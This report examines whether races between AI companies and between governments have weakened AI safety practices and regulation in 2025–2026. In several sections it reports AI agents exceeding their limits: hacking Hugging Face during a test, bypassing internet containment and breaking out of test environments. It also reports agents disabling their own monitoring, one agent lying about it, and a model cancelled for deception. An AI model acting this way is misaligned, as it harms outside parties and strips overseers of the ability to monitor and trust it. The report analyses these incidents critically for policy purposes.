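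Someone also has to be able to stop the work. Thiokol's engineers understood the danger but could only advise. The aviation regulator could have kept Boeing's new plane on the ground, but it didn't know how dangerous the plane was. People were most likely to stay careful when they both understood the danger and had the authority to stop the work, and when a delay wouldn't lose them the prize.

Beliefs about the race can matter as much as the race itself. The biologists expected defeat to do nearly three times as much damage as it did, and the bomb's builders overestimated Germany. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI. They have also underestimated it, as Ding did in his Senate testimony. Better intelligence could show either government that it has more time than it fears, or that its rival is closer than it thought.

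## Have AI companies cut safety work because of their rivals?

The leading American AI companies have close rivals and a great deal to gain by beating them, and they mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. If competition makes developers careless, there should be signs of it at these companies. Outsiders can look at how much money and compute a company gives to safety, how long it tests a model before release, what it has promised in writing, and whether it ever holds a model back. Most of the evidence comes from just two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

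### Money and compute for safety

None of the leading companies regularly publishes the share of its staff or compute that goes to safety, so outsiders can't tell whether that share has fallen, let alone whether rivals were the reason. OpenAI came closest to disclosing such a figure in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a team studying how to control superintelligent AI. It broke up the team ten months later, and people familiar with the team told reporters that it had never received that much. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But products bring in money whether or not a rival is close, so his complaint doesn't show that competition was to blame.

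A more recent figure covers only monitoring, which is one kind of safety work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute used for monitoring at roughly 20% of the compute used to run the monitored models. If a group of AI agents needs 100 chips, the systems that monitor them need about 20 more. That is a substantial amount, but the figure applies only to some of OpenAI's work, mainly training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. The amount has probably increased, because OpenAI monitored less of that work before the summer of 2026.

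### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had several months to examine OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but sometimes got only days for newer models. Shortly afterwards, as The Decoder noted, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on testing for severe dangers.

OpenAI explained its faster testing in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and was building automated tests to keep up. Experts would still carry out slower "deep dives", but the framework doesn't require one for every model. If the automated results stay below set levels, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can decide that no more work is needed.

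Shorter testing isn't always worse. Automated tests can repeat in an hour what once took people a week, and a small update may need less checking than a new model. But automated tests can only find problems that somebody has thought to look for. OpenAI also treated the faster release schedule as given and adapted its tests to fit. Close rivals are an obvious reason to release models faster, although a company without any might also want to sell each improvement as soon as it was ready.

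OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 shows how quickly the company can now move even when it has safety concerns. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

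OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release during those weeks, but it hasn't published its original schedule, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was. The pace of releases stayed high. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) describes two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, that followed within the month.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, linked levels of model capability to safeguards. If a model reached a new level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would hold back until they were. Williams and Freund describe this as a commitment to pause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company withdrew that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its new policy lists the precautions Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do. It also recommends stricter precautions for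 the whole industry, but Anthropic doesn't promise to follow those alone.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Tests could not show clearly when a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish.
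- Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth instead of safety rules.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Only the last of these reasons concerns what a company can do alone, and even that is partly a technical problem. Anthropic put more weight on rivals in its statements to the press. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" as well as a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

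Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. It says that if one developer paused while others continued with weak precautions, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected to face this dilemma, but it admits that "this situation has not yet arisen".

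The company replaced the promise with several that depend on its competitors. The first two promises in this table apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
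| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is careful | Match or exceed their precautions | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A close competitor is careless | None | It would "strongly consider" a pause |

Like the leader in *Racing to the Precipice*, Anthropic promises the most caution when it is well ahead. It promises the least in the situation in the last row, where the formal models predict the most danger.

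In November 2026 Anthropic announced, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. A clear lead over its rivals would commit it to wait, but it probably can't show one because OpenAI and Google are close behind.

The withdrawal is the best evidence that rivalry has weakened a safety commitment, because Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason. It is harder to say how much safety was lost. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, which it says it could sustain. It also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, though this is a weaker commitment than a promise to stop.

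### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published almost a year earlier, allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI.

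Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. OpenAI could then drop to 60% and still block more than the rival. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because attackers who already have the rival's model would gain less from OpenAI's. One careless developer could therefore lead others to weaken their safeguards without breaking their own rules.

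That developer could well be Chinese. In February 2026, OpenAI first released a model that it treated as having "High" hacking ability, one level below Critical. Open-weight models trail by six to seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index, so an open-weight model of similar ability might have appeared around August or September. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Yet OpenAI's posts about Astra in those months announced stricter safeguards and didn't invoke the clause.

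In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warned of a "vicious cycle" in which looser safety commitments speed up AI development, which encourages companies to loosen them further. California and the European Union now require developers to publish their safety policies. This may slow the cycle a little, because a company can still weaken its policy but would find it hard to do so quietly. In May OpenAI explained how its practices fit those rules.

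### Models that companies held back

Companies have also given up sales for safety. In April 2026 Anthropic, citing a leap in hacking ability, gave its new Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI judged the model to be about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). On 9 June, about two months after the restricted release, Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The delay was easier for Anthropic than it would have been for a company without such a lead.

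OpenAI slowed down without a comparable lead. In the summer of 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a test of their hacking ability. The company then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures.

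A month later OpenAI outright cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them. By 18 November the testing company Artificial Analysis was ranking a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer for a new top model.

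Self-interest explains part of this. GPT-6.1 was to be sold mainly on its ability to handle tasks without human help, and few firms would pay for an agent that lied about its work or exceeded its instructions. Customers have less reason to object to a model that is good at attacking other people, so the restrictions on Mythos are better evidence of caution that customers didn't demand. OpenAI also accepted some inconvenience for users of GPT-6 Astra, warning at its release that extra safety checks could slow or stop legitimate work.

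### Did haste cause OpenAI's agent incidents?

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. If haste had caused these cases, they would be the most direct evidence that racing makes AI less safe.

The Hugging Face breach is the closest example. OpenAI hadn't applied the safeguards on its public products to the test in which it happened, and retrospective tests led the company to believe that those safeguards would have prevented the breach. OpenAI had also focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left out some training and tests in which models used tools. A hurried company might leave such a gap, but so might one that was saving compute or had misjudged the danger, and OpenAI doesn't blame haste in its posts.

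More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look for the right problem, which was easy to find once OpenAI tested for it. After the breach, the company built a test that baited models to attack nearby security systems instead of doing their assigned task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so 56% of the time with the production safeguards off, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

Later disclosures are no clearer about the cause. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

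OpenAI has not blamed haste for the breach or these two cases. But it wrote the accounts itself, and a company has little reason to admit that it rushed. The AI industry has no equivalent of air-crash investigators, who could ask who set the deadline and who objected to it.

### What outsiders make of the companies' safety work

METR has examined Anthropic more closely than most outsiders can. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of part of an earlier risk report because it expected Anthropic to revise the text. METR's October review covered Anthropic's argument that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals.

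METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

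The review can't show that rivals caused these weaknesses, since a company with no competitors might also fail to solve a hard scientific problem. It does show why speed matters, because as models become more capable, we can rely less on their limitations to keep them safe, and safeguards have to improve at least as quickly as the models.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the withdrawn promise to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories included both safety researchers and people who want faster AI development, so they probably didn't all object for the same reason.

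Anthropic had defended itself against a similar charge in September. It told City AM that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). Its safeguards may compare well with those of its rivals and still not be good enough for what it is building, which is the critics' charge.

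*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They rated 24 risks over several anonymous rounds, in which they could read one another's reasons and change their answers. Competitive dynamics, meaning races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems, scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest score. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions.

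That number is easy to misread because the survey counted either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. Its definition of the risk also assumed that racing leads to unsafe releases, so the survey can't be evidence that it does. Competitive dynamics was not among the five risks that stayed above 10% when the experts assumed some practical precautions. They seem to regard it as more fixable than dangerous capabilities.

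### China, domestic rivals or investors

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that he complained that the two companies cared more about beating each other and global competitors than about safety. This is one person's account, given just after he left in protest, but he named the companies' rivalry with each other before their rivalry with global competitors, and that order fits other evidence.

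In the formal models, the nearest rival creates the most pressure. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first, second and third. The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind in early December. An American lab that delays a release by a month is much more likely to lose customers to another American lab than to a Chinese one. Anthropic didn't mention China in its February explanation.

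China still matters indirectly. Anthropic partly blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and American politicians and lobbyists have often cited China when opposing safety rules. Without such rules, each company has to worry that its domestic rivals won't slow down when it does. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow AI development without help from regulators, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since called for legal limits on the pace of every frontier lab.

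There is less evidence about investors. Companies that have promised rapid growth have a reason to release products quickly even without a close competitor, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it faced these criticisms. But investors can also lose money if there is a disaster. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) suggests that American companies may be learning that they can't please investors with products too dangerous to release, and notes that employees reportedly worry about the power of unreleased models. Neither point shows what investors have asked for in private.

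A company with no rivals would probably have made some of the same choices. OpenAI would still have automated many of its tests, because automation saves money, and Anthropic would still have struggled to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. But without rivals, OpenAI's clause would have no purpose, and Anthropic would lose its main argument against pausing, that careless developers would take over. Both companies also have a motive to exaggerate the pressure from rivals, because blaming it looks better than admitting they wanted the money.

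Rivalry doesn't affect every company's safety work in the same way. Meta and xAI compete in the same market, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh. It gave failing grades to one American, one Chinese and one European company. OpenAI paused training in August 2026, even though its rivals were at least as close as when it cut testing time. The difference was that its agents had just broken into another company's systems, and its next model was better at hacking than any it had released.

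## Have governments put speed before safety rules?

Anthropic said it withdrew its promise partly because governments had turned away from safety rules. The American government fits that description best. In 2025, President Trump scrapped the main federal rule on reporting safety tests, and its replacement is voluntary. The European Union postponed a large part of its AI law but began enforcing the part that covers frontier models. China requires more than the United States does before a chatbot is released to the public, though its officials mostly check for political content.

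The rules stood like this in early December 2026:

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before release | No federal requirement; developers can volunteer for a review of hacking ability | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, but need no approval | Public services need a security assessment and registration, mainly concerned with content |
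| Who can block a model | No federal agency has a general power to do so | The European Commission | The Cyberspace Administration |
| Penalties | State fines of up to $3 million | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for developers of general-purpose models | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
| Main changes since 2025 | Compulsory reporting ended; voluntary testing began | Rules on high-risk uses postponed; enforcement on frontier models began | Compulsory labels; new guidance on loss of control; a promise of faster legislation |
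| Reason given | Global dominance, then cybersecurity | Competitiveness, and missing technical standards | Keeping AI safe and under control while developing it |

### The repeal of Biden's order

President Biden signed the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) on 30 October. This executive order required companies to tell the government when they were training a very large model and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^26 calculations, more than any known model had used at the time. The order did not let officials stop a release.

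Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Six months later, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) justified this by arguing that American companies must be free of "bureaucratic red tape" if the country is to keep its lead. It said the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

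The word "foreshadowed" suggests that Trump's officials objected mainly to what the order might lead to. Companies were already running the tests and needed little time to report the results, so the repeal probably sped up American labs very little. But it deprived the government of a regular source of information about what the labs were building.

### The fight over state laws

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models, so the binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar but allows fines of $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law requires a company to get approval before releasing a model.

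The Trump administration has tried several ways to remove state AI rules. Its Action Plan proposed withholding federal AI money from states with "burdensome" regulations. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation put it into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ban in July 2025. That December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, and the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

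In March 2026 the White House (2026) sent Congress a framework for a national AI law. It recommended that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or act against the "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". It also asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. Security agencies would study frontier models and plan for their dangers. But if Congress enacted only these recommendations, California's and New York's rules would no longer apply, and no regulator would take over the oversight they provided.

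There is a good argument for a single national law. A company sells the same model in every state, and fifty sets of rules would be hardest on small developers. But this doesn't show that the national law should be weak. Weaker rules would also add little speed, because the Californian law mostly requires frontier developers to publish and report information, which a company spending billions on chips can easily afford.

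By the summer, members of Congress were discussing what the states should get in exchange. A draft from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would override some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators produced a tougher draft, described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). It too would override state laws, but unlike Biden's order, it would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models.

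### Voluntary testing after Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. Trump nearly abandoned an order on the danger of AI hacking, but signed it about two months after Anthropic's decision.

Trump had been due to sign an earlier draft of the AI executive order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. David Sacks had raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump said that day that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). On 2 June he signed a scaled-back version in private.

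Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, which the government and the developer choose together. This early access is meant to let organisations such as power companies and banks find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers have the model. Trump also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

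Suppose a company has built a model that can break into bank networks. It can give the NSA a month with the model and let banks use it to repair their systems before selling it to everyone, or it can release the model tomorrow. If NSA officials think the model is more dangerous than the company does, they can try to persuade the company to wait, but the order gives them no power to force a delay. Trump expressly ruled out using the order to create a licensing requirement.

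The law firm Ropes & Gray describes this as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment (Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026)). PPC Land calls it a full circle, which exaggerates its similarity to Biden's order. Biden made reporting compulsory and covered biological weapons as well as hacking, while Trump's tests are voluntary and cover only hacking. However, government experts who examine a model themselves may learn more than they would from a company's own test results.

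Outsiders can't judge how well the reviews work, because the government has kept the framework confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, including the left-leaning Public Citizen and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that some details might have to stay secret but warned that a process known only to the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

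The June order allows up to 30 days for checks before a new model is released, but the Department of War wants new models in military use within 30 days after release.

### The White House accord

Trump's next step left even more to the companies. On 29 September 2026 he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's new official name for all AI.) The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

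1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

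Banks organise their risk controls in a similar way, but regulators can also inspect a bank's books and fine it. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

Several of these practices were already in place at the six companies and hadn't always worked. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the model behind the Hugging Face breach bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. The outside auditor and the board committee could make more of a difference. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that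 heard such warnings directly might have taken them more seriously, provided it had the power to delay a project.

None of the four layers limits how quickly a company can build or release AI models. A company that tests for an extra month therefore still has no assurance that its rivals will do the same, which is the problem in the formal models.

The signatories also disagree with Trump's advisers about what comes next. Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord allows for future laws, and Congress could fairly easily turn the four layers into requirements, or it could decide that a law is no longer necessary.

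### What Europe postponed

The EU's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and a longer set of "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. The law has separate rules for general-purpose models.

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus delayed the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. National Law Review reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. A bank that lets AI reject loan applications therefore has sixteen more months to meet the Act's standards for such systems.

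Competitiveness was the main public reason for the change. Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister who spoke for the Council, called it a "decisive step towards a more competitive European Union". The change grew out of a campaign for simpler rules that followed Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's economic weakness. But the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance also weren't ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The EU might have had to delay the rules for that reason even without foreign competition.

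The amendment also did less for business than the talk of competitiveness suggested. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems, describes the changes as more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels mostly bought itself time. Legislators exempted machinery from the Act's direct requirements. But they also added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, and they cut the extra time companies get to start marking AI-generated content from six months to three.

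### What Europe began to enforce

The delay did not affect the rules on frontier models. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Act's highest fines, up to 7% or €35 million (EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert*), are for the practices it bans.

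The Commission has started to use these powers. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agent incidents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that it was time for such companies "to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

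A month later, the law faced what Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents as its first real test. The AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms, and lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One difficulty is that the Act covers models on the European market, while incidents such as the Hugging Face breach happened during the companies' own tests. If the Act doesn't reach those tests, the Commission could withdraw a finished model from the European market but could do little about a dangerous one still in the laboratory.

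The EU has therefore been slower to protect loan applicants and patients but has kept to its timetable on catastrophic risks. This may partly reflect its economic interests. Thousands of European firms use AI in high-risk ways and gain from the delay, while the frontier rules mostly affect American companies.

### What China checks before release

China's rules on public AI services are stricter than America's, although American opponents of regulation often assume that China takes fewer precautions. But the rules are designed mainly to deal with other dangers.

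Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots or image generators to the Chinese public have had to follow the government's interim measures on generative AI. If a service could influence public opinion, which most chatbots could, the company must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. The agency had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Regulators can order a company that breaks the rules to suspend its service, and can fine it under laws on cybersecurity and personal data.

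A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets out what the assessment should cover. It lists 31 risks in five groups, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions, plus at least 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

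Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content. Text, pictures, audio and video that might mislead people must carry a label they can see or hear. Companies must also add a hidden label to the file's data that identifies the service that made it. Online platforms must look for these labels and warn their users. The labels help people recognise fakes, but they can also help the government trace a video it dislikes.

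The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and official documents apply it both to machines that might injure people and to opinions that might weaken the Party. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) cites a July study by two research groups which found that China has increasingly built political requirements into its technical standards for AI, which treat departures from the Party's version of events as a security risk. When HRIC asked Kimi K3 what happened in China on 4 June 1989, the day of the Tiananmen massacre, the model suggested changing the subject, though it readily gave a detailed assessment of Donald Trump.

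A model could pass all these tests and still be dangerous. The questions check what it will write, so they are a poor way to find out whether it can break into a power company's network or would resist being switched off. The interim measures also don't apply to models that a company uses only for its own research. China, like the United States, has no clear requirement that officials inspect a powerful model before its developer starts using it internally.

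China's registration system already lets officials review models before they reach the public and stop a launch. If they decided that hacking ability or loss of control was a serious danger, they could add tests for it to a process that companies already know. The United States has no such system, so its officials would need a new law before they could require those tests.

### What Chinese officials have promised

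Beijing seems to be growing more worried about those dangers. In September 2026 it published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which explicitly adds the risk of losing control of AI, according to Thorbecke. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems at every stage from design to use (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, 2026).

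The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

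An essay in Qiushi is good evidence of what officials are now allowed to say in public, and a Chinese lab can cite it when asking for more time to test. But neither the essay nor the governance framework is binding, and China has promised legislation before. The State Council included a draft AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in its plan for 2025. Other Chinese officials still publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering, according to Thorbecke.

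Thorbecke argues that self-interest makes the change believable, because a Party so concerned with control has little reason to tolerate machines that nobody controls. The Party is therefore probably not indifferent to the danger, but it might accept some if it concludes that it needs powerful AI to protect itself.

### What Chinese labs do

Until recently, Chinese labs published very little about safety. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6%, or about 31 models. A lab may test a model without publishing the results, so this figure measures openness better than how carefully labs test, but it does mean that outsiders could check almost nothing.

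Several large Chinese AI companies changed their safety practices in the autumn of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with independent evaluations of frontier risks, the first such report from a major Chinese company. DeepSeek paid an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Z.ai carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages. Alibaba added new safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed, although keeping it closed also makes it easier to charge for.

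According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model that was much better at hacking than the previous one.

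Removing the material is harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse. When anyone can download a model, users can often strip out its refusals with a little extra training, but it's harder to add knowledge the model never had. A determined group could still collect hacking material and train Kimi on it. Releasing weights in stages has a similar weakness, since Z.ai can't take GLM-5.3 back after the last stage.

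Moonshot gave up some capability for safety in Kimi K3.1 Pro while competing with American labs and with Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai at home. This counts against the idea that no Chinese company will make that trade. We don't know whether others will give up more than a few points on a test.

### How Chinese and American models compare in safety tests

Independent tests from 2025 found that Chinese models were easier to misuse than the best American ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on it were also about 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions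 that the testers hid in their tasks.

The center belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in persuading customers to buy American. But a private test had found a similar weakness in an earlier DeepSeek model. In *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* (2025), the American technology company Cisco used an automated attack with 50 harmful requests. DeepSeek's R1 complied with all of them, while OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26%.

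Cisco's other results suggest that nationality isn't the whole explanation. The same attack worked 96% of the time on Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, and 86% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The American models differed from one another almost as much as the best of them differed from R1. A company that sells access to a closed model can also add filters and watch for abuse, which it can't do for copies of a model it has given away. China's labs mostly publish their weights, so some of their apparent safety problems come from the models being open.

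These results are too old to describe the models of late 2026, and they measure resistance to misuse, not whether a model might act against its users. According to Thorbecke, researchers at a Shanghai lab linked to Fudan University have since studied that second danger in five of the top open-weight models. They concluded that the basic ingredients of a loss of human control were already present and measurable. American models that broke out of their test environments have shown similar warning signs.

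An American official who wants to skip a safety test because China would skip it is only partly right about China. Chinese models were easier to misuse in 2025, and their developers published less about safety. But China required checks before release, which the United States did not, and Chinese labs have begun to publish the kind of tests that American labs publish.

### Why some rules became stricter during the race

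Competition with China hasn't made new safety rules impossible, as Trump's June order shows. In 2025 he abolished compulsory reporting because he thought regulation would slow American companies. After Mythos showed that an American model could find and exploit flaws in software that governments and banks depend on, he accepted a review before release, but made it voluntary.

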